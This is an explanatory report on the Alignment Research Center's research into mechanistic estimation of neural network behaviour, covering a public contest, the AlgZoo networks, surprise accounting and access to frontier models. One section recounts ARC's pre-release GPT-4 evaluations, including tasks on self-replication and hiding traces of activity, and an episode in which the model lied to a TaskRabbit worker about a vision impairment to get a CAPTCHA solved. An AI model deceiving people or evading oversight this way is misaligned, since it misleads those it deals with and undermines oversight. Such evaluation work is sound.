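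Real data raises a separate problem because the algorithm starts from a formula for the distribution of the inputs, while photographs and sentences come as collections of examples. Neyman suggests putting a generative model, which turns random numbers into realistic images, in front of the network and treating the two as one network. The input is then random again, but the generative model is a trained network, so the difficulty moves into the weights.

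### A public contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these results. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every unit. The ranking depends on the squared error in the last layer and, to a lesser extent, on how much computation the program uses. Programs may use sampling, the weights or both, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

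After a warm-up round, the organisers made the networks four times deeper and added $50,000 in prizes, as AIcrowd announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The second phase used wider and shallower networks and offered another $100,000 in prizes.

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
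| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains the second change. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and the organisers wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The last column suggests how much the new shape should help. Under the conjectured formula for the error, dividing the ratio of depth to width by eight would reduce the squared error by a factor of 8³ = 512 when *K* = 3.

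*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published solutions, gives more detail about the failure at 32 layers. The organisers' own code, using third-order cumulants, had a 46-fold gain at 4 layers but an unstable 1.3-fold gain at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Programs that tracked only means and covariances had a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling.

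Several of the successful programs used mechanistic calculations to aid sampling, although the calculations were too inaccurate to replace it. One team used a quick calculation of each unit's mean and variance to sort the units into those that are almost always off, those that are almost always on, and the rest. A unit outputs zero when it is off and behaves linearly when it is on, so the program could concentrate its samples on the uncertain units. Another team used a mechanistic estimate for the sixth layer to correct for chance imbalances in its samples, which reduced the variance of its final estimate by a factor of 2.39.

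The survey covers only the methods that participants chose to publish. One of these participants counted 864 entries that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented, and the teams at the top of the public ranking had published nothing. That ranking wasn't final, because AIcrowd was still re-testing the Phase 1 entries on new networks when Phase 2 began. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November.

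Phase 1 was a fair test of current methods, and sampling did better at that depth. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best possible estimator and allows it a constant factor more time. If cumulant propagation won Phase 2, that would be weaker evidence for the method, because the organisers chose the network's shape partly to help it.

### Why the networks were untrained

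Studying random networks lets ARC put off the problem of learned structure, which had led it away from language models. Random networks are a natural first case because training normally starts from random weights, and ARC hopes to adapt its estimates after each training step. The theorems also depend on randomness, because the proof that the error shrinks with width relies on sums of many unrelated terms, and the weights of a trained network are related.

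This choice had little to do with access to frontier models, since anyone can draw random weights for a network of any size. Greater width should help the algorithm, but a larger experiment would need far more computation to find the true averages. At a width of 256, this already took 17 billion runs per network.

The present method is designed for plain MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so the weights of a trained frontier model would not have helped it. Testing the method on them would probably have shown that it fails on learned structure, but the distillation experiment already suggests this with a student network of width 8. A frontier model could have given ARC examples of the structure that large-scale training produces, which a future method would have to handle. Those examples would have mattered more if ARC had finished the random case, but its researchers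 still can't match sampling in deep random networks, which have no learned structure.

Frontier models did assist with this work. ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like, and their use is one of its stated motives for holding the contest. Some of ARC's core problems now have a score that a program can try to improve, and it wants to be ready to take advantage of models as they get better at such tasks. ARC isn't sure it will learn anything general from winning programs that a model mostly wrote, so it offers a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, whose entrants must explain how their method works.

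## Tiny trained networks: the AlgZoo models

ARC's estimates for random networks depend on the weights having no learned structure. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny recurrent networks and transformers that do have learned structure. Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) and was trained on a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it worked on seriously has 432, and ARC has failed to fully understand it.

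ARC released the models during a dispute over whether researchers should try to understand networks completely or settle for partial understanding that is useful now. ARC favours complete understanding, but it thinks the people who share that aim have put too much work into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into completely understanding slightly complex ones. Other researchers had already studied small networks that do modular addition or check whether brackets balance. But ARC thinks the field is far from understanding the AlgZoo models in the sense ARC means.

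In that sense, explaining a trained network means mechanistically estimating how well it performs. If a network has to choose among ten positions, someone who hasn't looked at the weights can estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC counts this as a very crude mechanistic estimate. It grades estimates in two ways. The first compares their squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation, as in the matching sampling principle. The second, *surprise accounting*, is meant to show when an explanation is complete.

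### Surprise accounting

Hilton introduced this measure in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), which starts from work on proofs. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower limits on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the best limit but makes the proof very long, while a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but uninformative. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better limits for the same length.

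ARC liked the link between short proofs and good explanations, but it doubts that proofs can work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of a network, even parts that have little to do with the behaviour in question. These allowances add up and weaken the result. A heuristic explanation assumes no such interaction until someone points one out. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation for the same transformer, and his estimates came much closer to its true accuracy than the proven limits did.

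Surprise accounting measures an explanation in bits. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on that could have turned out otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts.

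Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has 8 inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs, so if each output were a coin toss, 256 TRUEs would carry 256 bits of information. The table shows how this total falls as someone notices more of the circuit's structure.

| What the explanation has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
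|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing the gate makes each TRUE much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to specify and saves only slightly more than that. But combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always output opposite values. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE.

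To judge whether a better explanation might exist, Hilton compares the total with the amount of *optimisation* (selection) that produced the behaviour. He had chosen one half of this circuit at random and built the other half as its negation. A circuit with every gate chosen at random would show the same pattern about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries. The explanation's 23 bits account for all of that selection, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

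ARC considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Under this definition, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided no other explanation has lower total surprise.

The count depends on which alternatives one considers possible. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit to the count only because Hilton assumed that the gate would otherwise have been an AND. In the discussion under the post, ARC conceded that much of its surprise accounting remained "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

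### The network with 10 parameters

ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the second-largest number. They read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons at each step:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*W*ʰʰ*h*ₜ + *W*ʰⁱ*x*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the current input number, *h*ₜ holds the current values of the hidden neurons, and the two *W*s are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the network picks the position with the highest score. A network with *d* hidden neurons and a list of *n* numbers therefore has *d* + *d*² + *nd* parameters. ARC tests the networks on random numbers from a normal distribution.

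| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this case by hand. After reading the first number, its two neurons hold ReLU(*x*₀) and ReLU(−*x*₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The first neuron ends up positive, which means the second number is larger, so the network picks the first position.

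The trained network does nearly the same thing. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so that Δ should be positive whenever *x*₁ is the smaller number. Because the neurons use ReLU, Δ follows a single linear formula for as long as the same neurons stay on. If we draw all the possible pairs (*x*₀, *x*₁) as points on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge,

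Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers specific to that wedge.

In four of the wedges, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. The other two contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, and there the network would be perfect only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ were equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048), so the line where the network changes its answer is tilted slightly away from the correct one, and the network gets the pairs between the two lines wrong.

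The tilt is about 1/(2 × 2¹¹) radians, and it produces a sliver of wrong answers on each side of the origin. Normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle:

2 × 1/(2 × 2¹¹) ÷ 2π = 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

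ARC then counted the surprise. It checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in *W*ʰʰ had an absolute value greater than 1, which came to 14 bits. Finding which coefficient was larger in each of four wedges added 4 bits. Finding that the coefficients agreed to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two wedges added 11 bits for each. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact.

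ARC thinks training plausibly used about that much optimisation, since it probably had to make the last two pairs of coefficients almost equal. ARC does not measure the optimisation separately, so its claim to understand this network fully depends partly on judgement.

### Why checking every region doesn't scale

The analysis worked because there were only six regions to check. In a longer calculation, each step can split every region into several, so the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

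The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes 10 steps. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so there are at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. Most of these can't occur. For instance, the sign of the first number determines the state of every neuron at the first step, so only two patterns are possible there. But even a tiny fraction of 10⁴⁸ would be far too many regions to check.

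There would also be too many regions for surprise accounting. Training can't have used more bits of optimisation than the weights take up. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the whole network takes up 13,824. An explanation that used one bit for each region would exceed that limit after 13,824 regions, so it couldn't count as full understanding even if someone completed it.

Sampling doesn't have this problem, because its error depends on the number of runs, not the number of regions. With 10,000 runs, it would typically estimate an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

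Even the 32-parameter network was too deep for ARC to accept a purely region-by-region explanation. Its researchers noticed approximate symmetries in the network, which let them do fewer calculations by treating some regions as near copies of others. Hilton produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the smaller one, but it learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

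### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions, as most researchers do when they study a network's internals. It found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. The table shows their values for the start of an invented list.

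| | First number: 3 | Second number: 1 | Third number: 5 | Fourth number: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 (largest before this number) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Neuron 4 (excess of this number) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum (largest so far) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but ignores the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because ignoring a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the maximum becomes the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

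These descriptions are approximate, and the errors get more serious for the more complicated neurons. They also cover only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections that are harder to separate. The hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to them.

ARC therefore knows enough to build a better network, but not enough to calculate why the trained one is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 90%. Explaining the method doesn't show how often small errors add up to a wrong answer. ARC expects that a good estimate will require an algorithm to do most of the work, using some combination of this search for meaningful neurons and the earlier use of regions and symmetries. It regards the analysis so far as a warm-up for that.

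### Attempts on ARC's challenge

ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method should be tested on many variants of the network. One way is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then average the squared error over the noisy copies. A better test, which takes more computation, averages over networks trained from different random starting points, and ARC supplies five of these. ARC says it would consider success on this network, or on most of the larger AlgZoo models, a major research breakthrough.

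Two readers posted partial explanations in reply to ARC on LessWrong. One of them approximated the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest had appeared. This explained 99.2% of the variation overall, though closer to 95% in some cases. The reader hadn't worked out how the weights produce this pattern or how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

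The other reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. He found that disabling almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and that the network seemed to encode the answer differently depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. In his description, the hidden values move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and their position on it indicates where in the list a number appeared. A correction about a quarter the size helps distinguish the largest number's position from the second-largest's.

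Someone then asked Keane whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. He worked out which neurons are on at each step and used this to combine the remaining steps into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. He wasn't sure that he had "exactly followed the brief", and he gave no estimate of the accuracy to compare with sampling.

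His linear calculations include only the largest two numbers, but the network's errors on ordinary lists come from the other eight. When he set those eight to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The calculations may correctly describe how the network finds the answer, but an estimate based on them alone would put its accuracy at 100%. To get to 95.3%, he would have to work out how often the smaller numbers cause errors.

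The challenge appears to have remained open through the summer. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on networks of this size as an intermediate target that "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve". The abstract of his talk mentions no solution.

### Whether large models have to wait for small ones

ARC argues that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so fully understanding these small networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model. Taken literally, this doesn't follow, because a language model that finds the second-largest number doesn't contain ARC's 432-parameter network and may use a different, tidier method. Someone could understand that method without understanding the small network.

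The argument is more convincing for general methods. ARC wants an algorithm that can explain any trained network. In AlgZoo, researchers can see every weight, choose the inputs and run the network billions of times. An algorithm that fails under those conditions isn't general yet, and access to a frontier model wouldn't fix it. The matching sampling principle also covers all possible weights, so ARC can't make an exception for small networks. As with the contest results, the failure so far doesn't refute the principle.

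A possible objection is that tiny networks are harder to explain, for their size, than large ones. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule because there are so many molecules that their differences average out. Some methods for explaining networks might likewise work only on large ones.

ARC's results on random networks give this objection some support. The estimates by Wu and colleagues improve with width, and matching sampling in narrow networks is still an open problem. The 432-parameter network has a depth-to-width ratio of 10/16 if we count each input number as a layer, which is five times the ratio in the first main phase of ARC's public contest, where variations of sampling tended to win. The comparison is loose because the formula for how depth worsens the estimates applies to random weights that differ from layer to layer, while this network reuses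 its trained weights at every step.

Training may also make small networks less orderly. ARC's hand-built network needed 22 neurons to do the task in an orderly way, and the trained one had only 16. Some of its neurons may have had to serve several functions, which would fit Keane's finding that the network relies on all 16.

There is a partial precedent from 2023, when the researcher Stephen Casper trained a small transformer on labels produced by a secret rule and challenged others to recover the rule. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn explained how the transformer labelled its inputs, but argued that it hadn't learned the rule and that recovering the rule from it would be intractable. Casper accepted this as a solution with a qualification, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*.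 Researchers who study a small network can therefore end up explaining an idiosyncratic method that it uses instead of the intended rule.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that larger trained networks would be easier to explain, and there is good reason to doubt it. A language model has far more neurons but also far more to learn than how to find one number in a list, so it may have just as little spare capacity. Researchers could test the objection without a frontier model by training wider networks on the same ten-number task and checking whether mechanistic estimates get closer to matching sampling. If the estimates improved this way, the networks' small size would explain part of AlgZoo's difficulty, and ARC would have less reason to insist on solving the smallest ones first.

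## ARC's tests of GPT-4 and the access its theory would need

While ARC's theorists were working on heuristic explanations, another team at ARC tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The team gave the model tasks and studied its behavior. ARC's theory would need a different kind of access, to the model's weights and probably to a record of its training.

### What ARC tested

Beth Barnes led the team, ARC Evals, which was recruiting by September 2022. She expected AI systems to become very dangerous at some point. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she says she wanted someone to check whether such systems were safe before anyone built them, and certainly before developers released them or gave them internet access.

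OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for problems with it. More than 50 took part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC got early access as part of this effort to assess whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

A language model only produces text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that carried out the model's instructions and returned the results. The model could use it to run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether, with a rented server and a little money, this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

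The model's tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces of its own activity and hiring people for simple jobs. When an action could do real harm, the researchers simulated the result. For example, if the model sent an email, ARC Evals would intercept it, and a researcher would reply in place of the intended target. The team also made small changes to the prompts to see whether the model could then succeed.

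In one test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

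Even so, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI called this a preliminary result, partly because ARC's access had been limited. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model, which might have made it better at these tasks. It also couldn't test the version OpenAI released, which accepted longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

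### From ARC Evals to METR

The team also worked with Anthropic and tested its model, Claude. In August 2023 the team reported on four agents it had built by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to tools. It announced on 19 September that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate non-profit called METR.

METR has continued this work on a larger scale. In 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Evaluation reports*. An outside organisation can do all this without reading a model's weights or observing its training.

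The history of ARC Evals therefore shows only that one part of ARC could test frontier models from outside while its theorists did not study them. The theorists might not have been able to use the same access. ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, which suggests that it didn't have the weights, since anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can fine-tune it. ARC Evals also described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work", although Christiano advised the team.

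### Explaining a network while it trains

In its basic form, the matching sampling principle is the claim that every network has a good explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In his account for the Alignment Research Center, Neyman gives a second version for practical use, which he calls "train and explain".

In this version, a training algorithm takes a random seed *s* and produces the network's weights, train(*s*). The seed stands for all the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the examples used at each step. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed and produces the advice, explain(*s*). It can take at most a constant times as long as training. The estimator *G* then has to satisfy

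E[(*G*(train(*s*), explain(*s*), *c*, *ε*) − *μ*)²] ≤ *ε*² · E[*v*].

As in the basic version, *μ* and *v* are the mean and variance of the network's output, and the estimator must be mechanistic and take about as long as 1/*ε*² runs of the network. But E now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

Because the explaining algorithm has the seed, it can follow each step of training. Neyman imagines it running in parallel with training and building the explanation as structure forms in the weights. He expects this to be possible under any limit on training's time or memory, with the explaining algorithm under the same limit. This is a formal version of the bet to which Christiano gives less than even odds. The guarantee of accuracy would also cover only the average over training runs, whereas a developer usually worries about one particular model.

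The estimator doesn't have to check the advice. Suppose that "training" consists of trying a million random networks and keeping the one with the strangest average output. Someone who saw only the chosen network might find no structure that explained its average, because the average was due to luck. An explaining algorithm that had followed the selection could supply the advice that the network was an unlucky draw, and the estimator would have to accept that advice without checking it.

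Neyman considers a stricter version in which the estimator can verify its advice. He would then let the estimator take longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, or a trillion times as long for a network with a trillion weights. He doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

ARC's work on networks with one very wide hidden layer includes a train-and-explain problem. The explaining algorithm receives the full transcript of training and must produce the polynomial coefficients that serve as advice, in time proportional to the transcript's length. ARC believes it can learn these coefficients during training. But the estimator that would use them was still unfinished in late 2025, so the version ARC would need for a frontier model had not yet worked even in this narrow case.

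### Why the finished weights may not be enough

Wu and colleagues conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any other kind, given access to the training trajectory or whatever other process selected the weights. ARC's reason for requiring this access comes from cryptography.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell from a scrambled version which of the two it came from. For example, if the two programs sort lists by different methods, anyone can run the scrambled version and see that it sorts lists, but can't tell which method the original used.

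Most cryptographers believe that such scrambling is possible for every program, and a neural network is a program. A scrambled network could still have a good explanation, perhaps the original program with a record of the scrambling. Nobody could find that explanation by studying the finished weights, but someone who had watched the scrambling would already have it. Similarly, a person who sees only the product of two large prime numbers may never find the factors that someone who saw the multiplication already knows.

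In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer describes how watching the training process might allow each fact the model learns to be added to the estimator's advice. Suppose the model learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, and people didn't know this. If the model later planned to use those chemicals to cause harm, the estimator's advice would already include the danger, so the estimator could count the plan as a catastrophe. Winer thinks extracting every such fact from the finished model would be completely infeasible, but doing so during training is probably possible.

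He notes that some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is sure to be honest. He considers that "very loosely correct". Developers would still need to train an ordinary network, and for economic reasons they would probably align it using the mechanistic one and then release the ordinary network.

The cryptographic argument shows that a method based only on finished weights could fail on a deliberately scrambled network, but not that ordinary training makes weights this hard to interpret. Researchers have learned a good deal from the finished weights of the AlgZoo networks, although they couldn't fully explain the one with 432 parameters. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so the possibility of scrambling is reason enough for it to seek more than the finished weights. Someone with a more modest goal might need only those weights.

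It is also unclear what form the record of training should take. Winer discusses AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, without human examples. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would determine the finished network, but recovering the network from it would mean training AlphaZero again. Winer suggests that useful advice might consist of several programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. A program that reproduced a language model's training would also need the text the model learned from.

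### What outsiders can get

The table compares the kinds of access that matter for this theory. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights that its developer saved partway through training.

| Kind of access | Run the model | Read its weights and activations | Follow its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a closed model | Yes | No | No |
| ARC's early access to GPT-4 | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
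| A model with public weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model with public checkpoints | Yes | Yes | At intervals |
| A network the researchers train themselves | Yes | Yes | At every step |

Researchers don't need a company's permission to test a model whose weights are public. Of the 13 evaluations that METR lists up to November 2025, it carried out ten in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish weights. Anyone with a model's weights could test a mechanistic estimator that needs only the weights. But ARC thinks it will also need a record of the model's training, which the weights don't provide.

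Some developers publish checkpoints too. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, come with 154 checkpoints each, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. EleutherAI also published the training data and the order in which it was used. Researchers with enough computing power could rerun the steps between checkpoints to get something close to a full record.

ARC could therefore try a train-and-explain method on a real language model without help from a frontier developer. It can retrain the tiny networks it studies now and record every step. A lack of access to frontier models doesn't explain why the method is unfinished at those sizes.

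Even the developer of a frontier model might not have a complete record of its training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so saving them after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200 petabytes. Running the explaining algorithm during training and keeping only the explanation would probably be more practical. ARC would then need a developer to agree, before training began, to let it work inside the training run. That is much more access than OpenAI gave ARC in 2022 and 2023, and more than a developer provides by publishing the weights after training.

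### Staff, money and computing power

ARC has always been small. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes an earlier stage, when it had three researchers (Christiano, Mark Xu and Hilton) and one person handling operations. All five full-time researchers it listed in September 2026 co-wrote that year's paper on random MLPs, which has six authors. To run a separate programme of experiments on large models, ARC would have had to take people off that work or hire new ones. When Christiano returned, he said ARC would probably grow rapidly over the following months.

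Public information about ARC's funding is incomplete. By July 2022, ARC had received more than $260,000 from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, but that figure is little guide to its budget four years later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge funding for their work on random MLPs from the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They don't give the amount or mention any computing power provided with it. Wilson Wu also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and Winer acknowledges a grant from the US Department of Energy.

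METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so funders will pay for some kinds of independent work on frontier models. ARC might not have been able to raise as much, because METR's tests give developers and governments information about current models, while ARC would be asking for money to try a method that doesn't yet work on small networks.

ARC Evals could test GPT-4 by sending it requests, but an explaining algorithm might cost as much to run as the model cost to train. If training cost $100 million, an algorithm that used the same amount of computation would cost another $100 million, more than METR raised in those six months. ARC would almost certainly need the developer to pay. Neyman assumes this in ARC's proposal, describing the extra computation as a price developers would pay to avoid catastrophe.

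Limited staff and money could therefore have kept ARC from running large experiments even if it had wanted to. But these figures don't show that ARC planned such experiments and dropped them for lack of resources. Its published work on small networks needed far less computing power than training a frontier model, and ARC still had unsolved problems with networks that small.

### Frontier models as assistants

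ARC does want better access to AI models to help with its own research. When Christiano returned in 2026, he advertised for an automation lead, an engineer who would build tools for ARC's researchers and organise their use of AI. The engineer would also secure access to models and computing power, and make sure ARC automated its work as quickly as possible. Its researchers were already using AI extensively.

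An assistant that writes code or attempts a proof is useful even without access to its weights. For this purpose, ARC mainly needs to use good models often enough and to pay for them. Christiano didn't explain what "securing" access would involve. It could mean higher usage limits, discounts or early access to new models, and a developer could grant any of these without letting ARC study how the model works.

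More access may not speed up all of ARC's research equally. An AI assistant can try many versions of a program for ARC's contest and keep the one that scores best, but a definition of "mechanistic" or "normal reason" can't be scored this way. Christiano warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop", work that looks good in the short term, and that people may struggle to judge AI-written solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them.

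## Whether the methods can extend to large models trained on real data

Suppose a developer let ARC follow the training of a frontier model from the first step. ARC's plan would still depend on four claims:

1. Everything surprising that the model does has an explanation.
2. An algorithm can find the explanation at a cost comparable to that of training.
3. The explanation can take in facts about the world that the model learned from its data.
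4. Someone can use the explanation to estimate rare catastrophic behaviour.

Two people who worked at ARC have raised the most detailed objections. Matolcsi left in January 2025 because he had come to doubt the agenda. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has a background in mathematics, spent about three months there on a work trial.

### Whether an explanation always exists

ARC's belief that explanations exist rests on a principle from mathematics. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians confidently believe some statements that nobody has proved. For example, most expect every digit to appear equally often in π. Gowers's answer is the *no-coincidence principle*: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, and nobody can see a reason they would be, so mathematicians assume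 they aren't.

The reason need not be a proof. Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this is so, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about primes. Hilton points out that the principle also differs from ordinary induction. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, someone reasoning by induction would expect the pattern to continue. The principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, which might or might not make it continue.

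Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (ARC, 2025) turns this into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which never give the same output for two different inputs. For a circuit that maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

A random circuit should behave much like a random shuffling of all the possible strings. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of having none is about

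exp(−2ⁿ) = exp(−1,024) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have this property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that a fairly short piece of advice can describe that structure. Formally, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and some advice, then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the algorithm accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does.

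If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC, like most computer scientists, thinks is false. The 1% allowance means the checker only has to recognise structure that could plausibly lead to the property. For example, some circuits leave their first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the rest. About 37% of these would have the property by chance, so the checker has to accept them all, including the ones that don't have it.

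ARC would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then stop believing that neural networks are explainable and change direction. Matolcsi already sees the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s, as a possible counterexample to the informal principle. The Hadamard conjecture is simple to state and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues at ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.

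In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob (2025) adds an objection from logic. A circuit might always output 0 because one of its parts looks for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there aren't any. Explaining this circuit fully would require knowing that the hypothesis is true, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof. Vaintrob concludes that the most ambitious versions of the principle are almost certainly false or unprovable. ARC's conjecture is weaker, since the advice doesn't have to be a proof. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but it thinks researchers could still find a checker that probably works.

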